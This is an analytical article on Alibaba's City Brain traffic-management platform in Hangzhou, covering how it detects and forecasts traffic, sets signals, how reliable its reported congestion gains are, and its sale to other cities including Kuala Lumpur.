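# Alibaba's City Brain in Hangzhou: AI traffic management and urban governance

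## The 2016 launch and how the system reads and directs traffic

In October 2016, the city government of Hangzhou and Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, launched City Brain, a data and artificial-intelligence platform. Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China, is Alibaba's home city. The platform was first used to manage traffic. Its software combines video from cameras at road junctions with location data from phones and vehicles to work out how much traffic each road is carrying, then adjusts the traffic lights accordingly. The city government later gave the City Brain name to a much wider system of its own, which covers parking and tourism, among other things.

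Hangzhou, a city of 7 million people, had once ranked fifth among China's most congested cities (CNN, 2019). In *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city*, Caprotti and Liu (2020) date the project to April 2016, when the city administration asked Alibaba for help. Their source for this is Alibaba, though the two geographers also interviewed technology executives and city officials in Hangzhou in 2018. That September, Hangzhou hosted the summit of the G20, the group of large economies. Before the summit opened, the city resolved to deal with its chronic congestion as a first step in tackling its wider problems, according to *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) for the United Nations cities agency UN-Habitat.

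The first trial began in September in Xiaoshan, a district across the Qiantang River from the old centre. Alibaba Cloud (2016) announced the project at its Computing Conference on October 13, when the trial was about a month old, and claimed that traffic in Xiaoshan was already moving 11 percent faster. The company presented City Brain as the city government's project, with 13 firms taking part and Alibaba Cloud supplying the computing and the AI.

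### Wang Jian and the 10 percent question

Wang Jian, a computer scientist who had founded Alibaba Cloud and in 2016 chaired Alibaba's technology steering committee, came up with the idea and became City Brain's chief architect. At the launch conference, he said that traffic lights and surveillance cameras sat on the same pole at junctions but nobody had ever connected them, according to the Shanghai news site Shine. Hangzhou had more than 50,000 cameras at the time.

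In an article that HackerNoon excerpted in 2017, he also made the broader prediction that data would come to matter more than land in urban development. The UN-Habitat report, of which he is the principal author, frames the idea as a question of whether a city could sustain good development on 10 percent of the resources it uses now.

Planners had long thought about congestion in terms of registered vehicles, of which Hangzhou had about 3 million. City Brain's engineers used cameras, magnetic sensors and GPS to count the vehicles moving at a given moment, and found only about 300,000 even at peak times. Wang and colleagues report the same ratio, about 10 percent, in a second, smaller Chinese city, where 120,000 of 1.18 million cars were moving. In a 2017 speech reported by China Daily, Wang said 1.2 million vehicles used Hangzhou's roads each day. That is four times the peak count, but both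 figures can be right because drivers travel at different hours.

Traffic lights have to handle 300,000 cars, not 3 million, so measuring those 300,000 gives a city a much better picture of its congestion than a vehicle register does. But the count falls far short of showing that a city could run on a tenth of its resources. Roads have to carry peak traffic, and the 300,000 are the peak. Wang and colleagues list a "City A" with the same two totals and 3,057 kilometres of road, or about 98 moving vehicles per kilometre. Since traffic bunches on the main roads, that is enough to jam them. The other 2.7 million cars also take up land while parked. The 10 percent question is therefore best read as a statement of ambition by the man who asked it.

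### From camera to forecast

*City brain*, a 2019 paper by Alibaba's engineers in *IET Smart Cities*, describes the platform as a continuous chain from "cognition" (recognising what is in the data) through search and prediction to intervention in the traffic. Most of the data is video. Hua Xiansheng, who led the visual-computing team at iDST, Alibaba's AI research institute, explained the choice in an interview, Alibaba Cloud's *Hua Xiansheng* (2017). He said that GPS has better coverage, but video gives the complete details of what is happening at a junction.

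City Brain combines camera footage with floating-car data, the positions and speeds that phones and vehicles report from the road. Floating-car data covers nearly every street but misses vehicles that aren't reporting, while cameras record every passing vehicle but only where they are installed. Much of the floating-car data comes from AutoNavi, Alibaba's map and navigation company (also known as Gaode or Amap). Alibaba Cloud's product page, *City Brain*, also lists Wi-Fi probes and mobile-phone carriers as sources, and Caprotti and Liu mention sensors on traffic lights. The police and other government bodies supply a large part of the data, so Alibaba could not have built the system without the city.

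*Free Flowing* (Li, 2019) quotes Min Wanli of Alibaba Cloud, who thought that watching all the footage would take some 150,000 police officers working around the clock. The software first detects vehicles, using a neural network to mark each one in every frame. It then tracks them by linking the marks from one frame to the next. This lets the system count a car crossing the junction once, rather than once per frame, and log its speed and whether it went straight or turned.

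Tracking ends where the camera's view ends. To follow traffic across the city the software needs re-identification, which means recognising the same vehicle or person in footage from different cameras. For a vehicle the number plate is the obvious key. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Spatio-temporal Graph-based CNNs for Traffic Prediction*, a paper from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, describe a chain of this kind, with detection, tracking and then plate matching between cameras. A plate that passes one camera at 8:00 and the next at 8:03 gives a travel time of three minutes for the road between them. (The paper doesn't name City Brain, but the 2019 *City brain* paper cites it.)

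Plates are often unreadable, so the system also has to recognize vehicles by their appearance. Before City Brain, Hua's team had built Pailitao, the feature of Alibaba's Taobao store that finds a product from a photograph, and Hua described the city version as the same approach in three steps. The software finds the object in the picture, identifies what it is and its properties, and then extracts a feature vector, a long list of numbers that represents the object's appearance. Similar-looking objects get similar vectors. If the system stores the vectors as the video comes in, it can later find a particular car by comparing its vector with the stored ones and returning the closest matches, without going back through the footage. Hua noted that the same index can also find criminal suspects.

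Hua acknowledged that matching cars is harder than matching handbags. A shopper will accept any copy of a product, but the system has to tell apart two cars of the same model with different owners, and their vectors may hardly differ. Poor resolution and blocked views make this harder, and in 2017 Hua said machines still could not compete with people on those problems. A few mismatches have little effect on a travel time averaged over hundreds of cars, but a single one can make a search for a particular car fail.

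The volume of video is a separate problem. Hua said that his team had made the video processing 20 times faster over most of 2017. Caprotti and Liu cite Alibaba's figure of more than 16 hours of video processed in 60 seconds, the speed needed to keep up with about 960 live cameras. By 2018 the platform had about 3,500 linked traffic cameras. The two figures may come from different dates or different hardware, but the software does not necessarily analyse every frame from every linked camera.

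The system then predicts traffic so that lights can change before a queue forms. Hua spoke of forecasting where jams would appear in the next 10 minutes. The 2018 forecasting paper, which covers forecasts up to an hour ahead, gives an idea of the method. It treats the road network as a graph, with a point for each place where traffic is measured and a link between each pair of points. The strength of the link between places $i$ and $j$ is $\exp(-T_{ij}/\sigma)$, where $T_{ij}$ is the driving time between them and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. Traffic at one place therefore strongly influences the forecast for a place a minute away but barely affects the forecast for one an hour away.

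Earlier methods of this type mostly fixed those links in advance. But travel times lengthen in a jam, so the network's effective shape changes during the day. The researchers therefore trained one part of their model to predict the links and another to predict the traffic, given the links. The second part first predicts traffic in the near future, then uses that prediction to forecast the more distant target.

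The average error on speed data from 207 road sensors in Los Angeles was 2.68 miles an hour for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and 3.41 for an hour ahead. A classical statistical method had errors of 3.99 and 6.90. The best rival neural network had errors of 2.77 and 3.60, so it already achieved most of the gain over the classical method, and the moving links added a little. The other tests used taxi GPS data from Beijing and roadside sensors near Chengdu. None of the tests used Hangzhou's cameras, so the results don't show how well City Brain forecasts traffic there.

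### Setting the lights

The system uses these measurements to produce a signal timing plan, which sets a traffic light's cycle, split and offset. The cycle is the time the lights take to complete one full round. The split is the green time each direction gets within that cycle. The offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next.

What a better plan can gain is easiest to see at a single junction, with a formula that the British researcher F. V. Webster published in 1958. This is textbook theory and not Alibaba's algorithm. Webster's cycle length, which keeps average delay close to its minimum, is

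$$C = \frac{1.5L + 5}{1 - Y}$$

where $L$ is the lost time, the seconds in each cycle when no traffic makes use of the junction because drivers are starting up or the junction is clearing. $Y$ is the sum of the flow ratios. An approach's flow ratio is the number of vehicles arriving in an hour divided by its saturation flow, the number that could pass in an hour of unbroken green.

For a junction of two roads with 10 seconds of lost time per cycle and flow ratios of 0.45 and 0.30, the cycle is (1.5 × 10 + 5)/(1 − 0.75), or 80 seconds. Splitting the remaining 70 seconds of green in proportion to the flow ratios gives the busier road 42 seconds and the other 28.

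If the two flows swap, as they might between the morning and evening rush, and the plan stays fixed, the busier approach gets the 28-second green. If the saturation flow is 1,800 vehicles an hour, that green can pass only 1,800 × 28/80 = 630 vehicles an hour. The approach receives 810, so its queue grows by 180 vehicles an hour while the other road has unused green time. Swapping the greens raises the busier approach's capacity to 945 vehicles an hour, and the queue stops growing.

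If half an hour passes before anyone changes the plan, 90 vehicles will be waiting. The new plan can handle only 135 more vehicles an hour than are arriving, so the backlog still takes 40 minutes to clear.

Offsets become outdated in the same way. Traffic moving at 40 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to travel between two junctions 400 metres apart, so the second light should turn green 36 seconds after the first. At 20 kilometres an hour the right offset is 72 seconds, and a plan designed for free-flowing traffic will stop the whole group of vehicles at a red light.

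Adaptive signal control, which changes signal timings in response to measured traffic, is decades older than City Brain. By the early 1980s, systems such as Sydney's SCATS and Britain's SCOOT were adjusting lights using detectors in the road surface. Alibaba mainly added traffic data from cameras and phones across a whole city, and the computing power to process it.

Alibaba has said much less about the rule that sets the signals than about its computer vision. According to the launch announcement, lights would adjust in real time, and a green would extend automatically "when a vehicle changes direction". Shine reported that the software counted the cars going straight, left and right at one junction and used the counts to set signal durations at junctions further along, with the option of rearranging lanes or banning turns.

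The closest thing to an algorithm is a patent by Min, Wang and Wang, which Alibaba first filed in February 2017. Its abstract describes calculating a traffic parameter for a junction and using it to calculate a "reference adjustment length" for each phase of the signal cycle. Applied to the worked example, that sounds like adjusting the split in the plan already running by a number of seconds. The patent does not prove that Hangzhou's lights use this method.

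An engineer could not rebuild the controller from these descriptions. They omit how much it may change a green light's timing in one step, how it coordinates each junction's offset with its neighbours', and which measure it minimises. Minimising total delay, the number of stops or the longest queue can each require a different signal plan.

At some junctions, the software set the lights itself. Shen reported in *Alibaba's City Brain project wants to help governments manage cities in China* that Hangzhou's traffic police had authorized City Brain to control certain lights, which Alibaba put at 24 downtown and 104 in Xiaoshan. The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020) also describes the system turning lights red or green based on live road conditions, and gives the same figure for Xiaoshan. According to *Free Flowing*, City Brain controlled half of the lights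 at Hangzhou's expressway entrances by late 2019 and reassessed its settings every two minutes, which leaves little time for an engineer to approve each plan.

Reports are vaguer about the rest of the network. CNN wrote that the platform "coordinates" more than 1,000 signals, and *Alibaba Cloud Launched 'ET City Brain 2.0' in Hangzhou*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, puts over 1,300 lights within the area the system covers. Neither states that software sets all of these lights, and the 128 in Shen's report are about a tenth of the 1,300. None of these accounts describes police engineers approving proposed plans or explains how an officer overrides the software, although police who can hand over control of a light can presumably take it back. Almost all the evidence comes from Alibaba, the city and state media. Shen's article disclosed that Alibaba owned the outlet that published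 it.

### Incidents and green corridors

The system also uses the same cameras to detect incidents. Engineers trained it to recognise 12 kinds, including jaywalking and hit-and-runs, and Caprotti and Liu cite Alibaba's figures of more than 2,500 reports a day at 95 percent accuracy. When the software flags an incident that needs an officer, it sends an alert to an officer's smartphone without going through a dispatcher. By 2018, about 200 traffic officers were receiving these alerts.

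If "95 percent accuracy" means that 95 of every 100 reports are right, the system produces around 125 wrong ones a day. That figure would not include real incidents the cameras miss, which is the more serious failure in the case of a crash. Alibaba's product page gives a slightly lower figure, above 92 percent, for one deployment. Hangzhou requires drivers to be polite to pedestrians, and a taxi driver told Caprotti and Liu how a wrong report could penalise him. If a camera caught somebody walking around his car at the wrong moment, he said, it would class him as rude, and he would lose three licence points and pay a fine of 100 yuan. This is one driver's account, but it illustrates a real difficulty, because judging whether a driver gave way to a pedestrian is much harder than recognising the car and the person.

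City Brain's other intervention is the green corridor, a run of green lights timed to let an ambulance or fire engine through. This is the same problem as setting offsets, but for one vehicle instead of a platoon. The software picks a route using the speed and number of vehicles on each road, estimates when the ambulance will reach each junction, and turns the lights green along the way. Each light has to change a little early so that any queue ahead of the ambulance has time to move.

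*Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (Li, 2018), a China Daily advertorial, gives the most detailed description of an ambulance run, a field test on October 9, 2018. An ambulance in Xiaoshan drove seven kilometres through 21 traffic lights in about 14 minutes, on a route that normally took nearly half an hour. The software had used data from mobile maps and road cameras to compare several routes, and it produced its plan within a second. Ying Donghui, a deputy chief of the district's public security bureau, directed the test from the police command centre, where he followed the ambulance on a screen. His officers had run more than 60 such tests in the preceding months.

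The saving is plausible, since an ambulance that never meets a red light ought to be much faster, but its size is harder to trust. The police had planned the call, and the ambulance was standing by for it. Its time was compared with a typical half hour for the route, not with the time of a second ambulance sent out the same morning without the green lights. The article also gives no figure for the delay to drivers on the side roads, who had to wait while the ambulance had priority at each of the 21 lights.

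## The citywide expansion of 2018 and the evidence that congestion fell

On September 19, 2018, Alibaba Cloud and the Hangzhou government announced City Brain 2.0 at the company's Computing Conference. The system, which had begun in one district, now covered 420 square kilometres across three. The new version also gave firefighters the location of gas pipes and the position and water pressure of nearby hydrants. A firefighter quoted by Alizila said his service used to phone each unit in turn.

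The 1,300 lights in the system still covered only about a quarter of the crossroads in the three districts, according to Caprotti and Liu. That implies some 5,200 crossroads, many of them presumably without lights. Caprotti and Liu count 3,500 linked traffic cameras, but Jin Zhi, the head of the city's public security bureau, gave the number as 4,500 in Xinhua's *Alibaba Cloud's City Brain solution improves urban management in Hangzhou* (2018). Neither source defines "linked".

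### Speeds, minutes and ambulances

The best-known result is a 15.3 percent improvement, but sources disagree about what improved. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that cars moved 15.3 percent faster on the roads around 128 junctions after a year of City Brain control. Caprotti and Liu cite Alibaba for a 15.3 percent rise in average travel speeds, without mentioning the junctions. Chongqing Daily's *杭州城市大脑 赋予一座城市思考的能力* (2020) reports a 15.3 percent fall in a "delay index" on a single pilot road, the Zhonghe–Shangtang elevated road, compared with the period before the pilot. The index fell by 8.5 percent on Moganshan Road, an ordinary main road.

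These can't all be the same measurement. A delay index is normally travel time divided by the time the trip would take on empty roads, so a fall of 15.3 percent shortens the trip by 15.3 percent. A 15.3 percent rise in speed shortens it by $1 - 1/1.153$, or 13.3 percent. That difference is small. Where the gain occurred matters more, because traffic on an elevated road meets signals mainly at the ramps. If Chongqing Daily is right, the famous figure is the better of two pilot results, and the ordinary street with traffic lights improved about half as much.

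Alibaba Cloud similarly claimed an 11 percent increase in traffic speed for Xiaoshan at the 2016 launch. According to Chongqing Daily, speeds in that trial rose by 3 to 5 percent on average and by 11 percent at most.

Alibaba also claims a saving of about three minutes per journey. Yicai Global, citing the state-backed news site The Paper, reports this saving for commutes in Xiaoshan. If it comes from the 15.3 percent rise in speed, which would cut journey times by 13.3 percent, the original journey took about 23 minutes. That is a plausible length for a drive across town, so the two claims are consistent if the whole drive is on roads that sped up by that much. A commuter who spent half of those 23 minutes on streets where traffic did not speed up would save about a minute and a half.

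Caprotti and Liu also repeat Alibaba's figure of a 9.2 percent fall in peak-hour congestion. This figure is harder to assess because Alibaba's term "congestion rate" could refer to the length of jammed road, the time lost in jams or the number of slow junctions.

Yicai Global reports that City Brain detected more than 500 incidents a day in 2017 with 92 percent accuracy, while the later figures are 2,500 a day and 95 percent. More reports are an improvement if police learn of crashes sooner than they would have by phone, but neither set of figures includes that comparison.

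Jin told Xinhua that green corridors made ambulances' arrival time "48.9 percent faster", which CNN reported as a halving. CNN is correct if the time fell by 48.9 percent, but if the ambulances' speed rose by that much, the time fell by only about a third. Yicai Global reported that emergency response times in Xiaoshan fell by seven minutes, so if they halved, a typical response had taken about 14 minutes. None of these reports gives the number of runs behind the average or separates real emergencies from police tests like the one Li described. Without those details, "halved" is only a claim about what a green corridor can do under favourable conditions.

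Caprotti and Liu object to the whole set of measures. They argue that Alibaba judged success over days or weeks, by whether the components worked. The short period is a particular problem for traffic because when a road gets faster, some drivers switch to it from other routes or hours, and part of the gain disappears over the following months.

### From 5th to 57th

Simon Hu, the president of Alibaba Cloud, told the same 2018 conference that City Brain had moved Hangzhou from 5th to 57th on the list of China's most congested cities. CNN repeated the ranking, as did a 2020 report to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

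The ranking comes from Alibaba's own AutoNavi (Amap), with Alibaba Cloud as a co-publisher, so it is not an independent check on City Brain. AutoNavi does have very good data, from taxis and other commercial fleets and from 700 million app users, and there is no sign that it doctored Hangzhou's numbers.

The ranking also grew from 60 cities to 100. Hangzhou was 5th of the 60 cities that AutoNavi ranked in the second quarter of 2016, as Huanqiu (2016) reported, and 57th of the 100 in Amap's *中国主要城市交通分析报告* (2018) for the second quarter of 2018. If the original 60 all stayed in the ranking, up to 40 of the 56 cities above Hangzhou in 2018 could be newcomers, and Hangzhou would have placed between 17th and 57th among the original 60.

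The ranking uses a peak-hour delay index:

$$\text{delay index} = \frac{\text{actual travel time}}{\text{free-flow travel time}} = \frac{\text{free-flow speed}}{\text{actual speed}}$$

In 2018, Hangzhou's ratio of free-flow speed to rush-hour speed was 41.33/25.08, or 1.648, with both speeds in kilometres an hour. Chongqing, in third place, had a ratio of 49.05/25.22, or 1.945. Rush-hour traffic was slightly slower in Hangzhou than in Chongqing, but Hangzhou ranked 54 places better because its roads are also slow when they are empty. Hangzhou appeared much more congested on other measures in the same table, with the 32nd-slowest peak speed, the 29th-worst delay index over the whole day and the 15th-worst outside the rush hours.

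In the middle of the table, a small change in the index also moves a city many places. Hangzhou's index was 3.2 percent lower than a year earlier, so it had been about 1.70 in the second quarter of 2017. At 1.70, the city would have ranked 39th in the 2018 table, 18 places from its actual position.

Still, traffic in Hangzhou did improve. In the second quarter of 2016, its peak speed was 20.59 kilometres an hour, the slowest of the 60 cities. By the same quarter of 2018, it had risen 22 percent to 25.08, a large change for a city in two years.

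The timing of the fall in congestion is a problem for Hu's explanation. In the second quarter of 2016, Hangzhou ranked fifth among the six cities with an index above 2.0. Its index fell to about 1.70 by the second quarter of 2017, a drop of roughly 15 percent or more, and then fell by 3.2 percent over the next year. This assumes that AutoNavi measured the same roads in the same way, and the free-flow speeds implied for 2016, between 41 and 45 kilometres an hour, are at least consistent with the 2018 figure. City Brain only moved beyond its early trial in October 2017, when, according to Chongqing Daily, version 1.0 came out and the pilot area grew. A trial that raised speeds in part of Xiaoshan by 3 to 5 percent cannot have cut travel times across Hangzhou by 15 percent, so most of the improvement must have had other causes.

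Hangzhou had also been falling in the congestion rankings before City Brain existed. It ranked 2nd in the second quarter of 2015, according to Liu (2015), and 4th of 45 cities for the full year, according to Wenhui Daily (2016). *济南成为我国2016年最拥堵城市 北京排第三* (Gao, 2017) ranks it 8th for 2016. A city's rank also depends on traffic in other cities. When Shanghai dropped out of the top three in 2015, residents told Liu that their roads were as bad as ever and that other cities had got worse.

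The baseline quarter, the second of 2016, was unusually congested, which made Alibaba's later results look better. Heavy rain worsened traffic nearly everywhere, and Huanqiu reports that congestion rose markedly from the previous quarter in 80 percent of the 60 cities. Hangzhou was also busy with road and building works in the final months before the G20 summit in September. Some recovery by 2017 was therefore likely even without changes to the traffic lights. Roadworks continued after the summit, though their extent is disputed. Wang Jian said in 2018 that 20 percent of Hangzhou's roads were under construction, while Amap put closures and works at 2.4 percent of road length in the area it surveyed.

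Traffic was easing in other cities as well. TechNode (2017) reported that 77 of the 100 cities in AutoNavi's survey improved in the second quarter of 2017, and that the share of drives under five kilometres had fallen from 57.1 percent to 34.7 percent in two years. The survey partly credited shared bicycles and ride-hailing, although the bike-sharing company ofo was one of its co-publishers. For all of 2017, *Traffic improves in more than half of major cities* (Xin, 2018) counts 51 cities that improved and 22 that got worse, and *Jinan ranked most congested city in 2017* (Sun, 2018) reports that congestion fell by 2.45 percent nationally. Congestion fell much more in Hangzhou, so national trends explain only part of its decline.

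Local transport policy may also have reduced congestion. Hangzhou extended its second metro line through the city centre in 2017, which gave some drivers an alternative. It had restricted rush-hour driving by licence plate since 2011 and capped new car registrations since 2014. Neither rule was new in 2016, so neither explains a sudden improvement, but a cap keeps more cars off the road each year. AutoNavi's 2018 report lists Hangzhou among the ten most improved cities but gives no reason, though it suggests causes for some other cities, such as a newly connected expressway network in Jinan.

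In the same report, AutoNavi measured the lights more directly by scoring junctions in five big cities on how poorly the signals matched the traffic arriving from each direction. Between the first and second quarters of 2018, the mismatch in Hangzhou grew by 9 percent in the morning peak and 4 percent in the evening. It grew in the other four cities too, most in Shenzhen and least in Guangzhou, where it rose by 4 and 2 percent. Some of the rise may be seasonal, because Chinese New Year falls in the first quarter, and a change over three months is little guide to how good the lights were to begin with. Still, City Brain was expanding during this period, and Hangzhou's lights were not improving relative to other cities'.

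Ye Bojie, a driver for the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, told CNN in 2019 that three kilometres had once taken him 40 minutes, which is walking pace, and that conditions were "much better now". He was well placed to notice the change, but he had no way of knowing whether the software, the metro or the end of the roadworks had caused it.

Later rankings can't extend the series because they aren't directly comparable with Hangzhou's 57th place in 2018. China Daily's *Chongqing tops country's traffic congestion list in Q2* (2019) shows that AutoNavi's list had shrunk to 50 cities by mid-2019. Amap (2025) rates road traffic in 50 cities on several indicators instead of a single delay index.

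### Evidence from outside Hangzhou

The broadest statistical test of Chinese smart-city policy is *Could a Smart City Ameliorate Urban Traffic Congestion* (2020). It covers 187 cities from 2008 to 2017, of which 58 joined a national smart-city pilot programme that began in 2012. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{pilot}_{\text{after}} - \text{pilot}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{other}_{\text{after}} - \text{other}_{\text{before}})$$

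Suppose the average trip shortens from 30 minutes to 26 in the pilot cities and from 30 to 28 in the rest. The method attributes two of the four minutes saved to the programme, assuming trips in the pilot cities would otherwise have shortened as much as those elsewhere. The account of Hangzhou's fall from 5th to 57th in congestion rankings lacks this comparison.

The pilot cities improved more. The effect became statistically significant in 2014 and grew each year to 2017. Because the pilot cities were already richer and spent more on science, the researchers repeated the analysis on 37 pilot cities and 96 similar non-pilot ones, and the result held. It also held separately for eastern and central China, but not for the west.

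The study measures congestion as a ratio of road area and buses to population. The researchers say that this ratio correlates closely with AutoNavi's index, but they acknowledge that they lacked direct measures such as peak speed. The ratio can't be used to judge City Brain, because retiming traffic lights doesn't change it, while adding roads and buses improves it even if traffic moves no faster. The year-by-year estimates also start in 2012, so they don't show whether the two groups were following parallel trends before the programme began. City Brain was running for only about the last 16 months of the data, and the study does not test it separately.

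Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) provide a more relevant estimate in *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission*, in *Nature Communications*. They found that adaptive signals using large-scale traffic data cut trip times in China's 100 most congested cities by 11 percent at peak hours and 8 percent at other times. Wang and colleagues put the resulting reduction in carbon dioxide at up to 31.73 million tonnes a year. That would be about 3 percent of China's transport emissions, which were 996 million tonnes in 2021 according to Critchley (2025), in *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions*.

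An 11 percent cut in peak trip times is close to the 13.3 percent cut that Alibaba's speed claim implies, so the claim looks plausible for well-chosen roads. But this is weak confirmation, because the percentages come from simulations, as Critchley notes, and two of the researchers, Jie Fang and Kan Wu, work at the City Brain Research Institute in Hangzhou and co-wrote the UN-Habitat report with Wang Jian. Like the 15.3 percent figure, the result has changed in retelling. The OR Society's *Big Data for Smarter Traffic Signals* reports the 11 percent cut in trip times as an 11 percent cut in peak-hour emissions.

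Computer scientists have also tested many signal-control algorithms on a simulated four-by-four grid of Hangzhou junctions, with traffic based on real records. The 2021 KDD Cup, the annual contest of a leading data-mining conference, included a City Brain Challenge on a much larger simulated network, using data from the city of Nanchang. Entrants competed to serve as many vehicles as possible before delays passed a set limit.

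These benchmarks can show which algorithm is better under identical conditions, but not what happened on Hangzhou's streets. The algorithms are the researchers' own, and nobody has shown that Hangzhou's lights run any of them. In a typical test the controller receives an exact count of waiting cars, whereas a real one depends on cameras that miss vehicles in rain or behind a bus. The simulated drivers make the same trips however fast the roads become, and the simulations leave out double-parking and electric bicycles riding through turning traffic. The algorithms are usually compared with a simple fixed timing plan, which may be much worse than what Hangzhou's traffic police were already running. An algorithm could therefore beat that plan by 30 percent in the simulator without improving on the police's timing.

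Hangzhou could have tested City Brain properly at fairly low cost. The system went from 128 controlled junctions to an area with 1,300 lights, and the city could have chosen at random which groups of similar junctions joined first. The junctions still waiting to join would have served as a control for the effects of rain, the metro and shared bicycles. Engineers could also have switched the same roads between the old timing plans and City Brain's in alternate weeks for a few months. Either test would need to measure delays on side streets as well as main roads, and to run long enough for drivers to change their habits. Speed data from a company with no stake in the result would also help. The navigation firm TomTom is one candidate, since its *Traffic Index 2018* (2019) already covered Chinese cities. To assess the effect on ambulances, the city would need to release times for all emergency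 calls, by district, from before and after it introduced green corridors.

Neither Alibaba nor the city appears to have published anything of this kind. The closest evidence is Chongqing Daily's before-and-after figures for the elevated road and Moganshan Road, which include no untreated road for comparison. City Brain probably sped up traffic on some of the roads it controlled, by between a few percent and the low teens, but the evidence does not show that it caused Hangzhou's fall to 57th.

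## Sale to other Chinese cities and to Kuala Lumpur

Other cities began adopting City Brain long before anyone could say how much it had helped Hangzhou. In January 2018, Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Launches AI-Driven 'City Brain' in Malaysia* reported that it was in six Chinese cities, including Hangzhou and nearby Suzhou. Yicai Global's *Malaysia to Adopt Alibaba Cloud's City Brain to Improve Traffic Flow* reported trials in seven. Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud ET City Brain Help Malaysia to Ease Traffic* (2018) names Quzhou, a smaller city in Hangzhou's province, as one of the seven. Macau and Haikou, the capital of Hainan province, also signed up.

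Caprotti and Liu learned from interviews that City Brain was running in 15 other Chinese cities and in Kuala Lumpur by the end of 2018. In September 2019, Alibaba counted 22 Chinese cities plus Kuala Lumpur. Four years later, Wu (2023), in *Smart Cities Deep Dive*, still put the number at "over twenty", so either sales had slowed sharply or writers were repeating an old figure.

It is also unclear from these counts whether a city had to retime all its lights or only try one module to qualify. The result Alibaba advertises for Suzhou is a 17 percent rise in passenger numbers on the pilot bus routes. Without figures for the neighbouring routes, it is impossible to tell how many of the extra passengers had switched from another bus.

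Hangzhou's reported success was the main selling point. A Hangzhou transport official said that more than 70 mayors had visited. They could see the control room, but they couldn't tell from a visit how much of the improvement City Brain had caused.

National policy also encouraged Chinese cities to buy. China included smart cities in its five-year plan for 2011–2015, and Caprotti and Liu cite a 2018 finding that 89 percent of prefecture-level cities, the tier below the provinces, had smart-city projects. Wu quotes Xu Chengwei of Singapore Management University, who thinks "political and technological ambition" drove these projects more than market demand.

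Prices are harder to find than adoption counts. One complaint is that smaller places paid hundreds of millions of yuan for city brains and got little use out of them. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a system costs 300 million yuan and saves each driver three minutes a day, and a driver's time is worth 30 yuan an hour. With Hangzhou's 1.2 million vehicles a day, the time saved is worth 1.8 million yuan a day and covers the price in under six months. With 100,000 vehicles, covering the price takes five and a half years, excluding running costs. A small city probably also has less congestion to remove, so its drivers would save less than three minutes.

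### Kuala Lumpur

Alibaba Cloud launched "Malaysia City Brain" on January 29, 2018, with the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), a government agency, and Kuala Lumpur City Hall (DBKL). Alibaba Cloud (2018) called it the first use of City Brain outside China. A proof of concept had been under way since August 2017, according to OpenGov Asia's *Kuala Lumpur to adopt 'City Brain' for AI-supported traffic management*. City Hall provided the camera feeds and Alibaba the platform.

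Two reports published in the same week gave different figures for the size of the Kuala Lumpur system. BusinessToday's *MDEC and Alibaba Gives the City a 'Brain'* (2018) reported 382 camera feeds and 281 junctions in the city centre, while Singh's *Malaysia's AI ambitions get City Brain boost from Alibaba Cloud* (2018) reported 500 cameras and 300 traffic lights. The lower figures seem to describe the starting point and the higher ones the full first phase. By either count, Kuala Lumpur had fewer than two cameras per junction, compared with about 2.7 per traffic light in Hangzhou. One camera can sometimes cover two approaches, but traffic on many approaches must have gone uncounted.

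Floating-car data could fill some of those gaps. Alibaba had AutoNavi for this in China, and in Malaysia it turned to the ride-hailing company Grab. Grab agreed in April 2018 to supply anonymised speeds and travel times for popular routes, according to The Star's *MDEC and Grab MoU on Malaysia City Brain project* (2018).

Besides better traffic, MDEC wanted data for the data professionals it had been training. Its chief executive, Yasmin Mahmood, told Singh that they were "starved of data" and that this was why the agency was championing the project. City Hall's traffic data would go onto Alibaba's platform, and local companies would build products with it. Simon Hu of Alibaba Cloud said making money in Malaysia was not the priority. He also declined to say how much Alibaba was investing there, according to Malaysiakini's *Alibaba to take on KL's traffic in first foreign project*, a Reuters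 report.

Alibaba still had a commercial reason to be generous, because it rents out computing power and a city's cameras produce video continuously. At 4 megabits a second each, 500 cameras would send about 21.6 terabytes of video to its cloud every day.

The Malaysian side does not seem to have set firm limits on what City Brain could be used for. Pandaily lists transport, urban planning, environmental protection and "other fields". Hu was already talking about manufacturing and agriculture, and only the first phase was restricted to traffic. Pandaily does not mention policing, but "other fields" could include it.

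### Who would hold the data

The sharpest criticism came after Najib Razak, the prime minister who had built close ties with Beijing, lost the May 2018 election to Mahathir Mohamad. Mahathir said his government could renegotiate unpopular Chinese investment deals. In June, The Diplomat's *China's Brain, Malaysia's Pain* (2018) urged him to scrutinise City Brain as well as railways and other infrastructure, treating the system as a matter of sovereignty and social control. Yasmin had herself described the project in political terms, telling CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, that it followed naturally from Malaysia's commitment to the Belt and Road, China's international investment programme.

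Wu explains that cities importing these systems may not fully control where their data is stored or who can see it, because the systems are too complex for the buyer to inspect easily. Alibaba opened a data centre in Malaysia in 2017 and a second in 2018, so footage could be stored there, but engineers in Hangzhou might still be able to open it. Singh reported that the AI was researched and developed in China, which made remote access a reasonable question.

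An opinion article is not evidence that Alibaba misused Malaysian data. The new government did not stop the project, and a senior official from its communications ministry attended the launch of the next stage in May 2019.

### A pilot without a published result

BusinessToday had expected the Kuala Lumpur pilot to finish by May 2018. But the system was still on trial and collecting data around the city centre when Alibaba held a conference in Hangzhou, apparently the one in September 2018, according to Malaysiakini's *Alibaba's City Brain to be implemented in other parts of M'sia*. In April 2019, The Star's *Kuala Lumpur set to become smart city next year* gave 2020 as the completion date.

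In the next stage, Alibaba partnered with Sena Traffic Systems, a Malaysian maker of traffic-light controllers. Alibaba Cloud (2019) said that it would supply City Brain and computing, while Sena would design the lights and run them with its own patented algorithm. Alibaba's main role was therefore to measure traffic. Sena's managing director, Tan Boon Hock, said that Alibaba's use of cameras would give his company better data. His technical adviser, Leong Wei Mun, said that the system could change the lights to shorten a jam, whereas the navigation app Waze can only show the jam to drivers.

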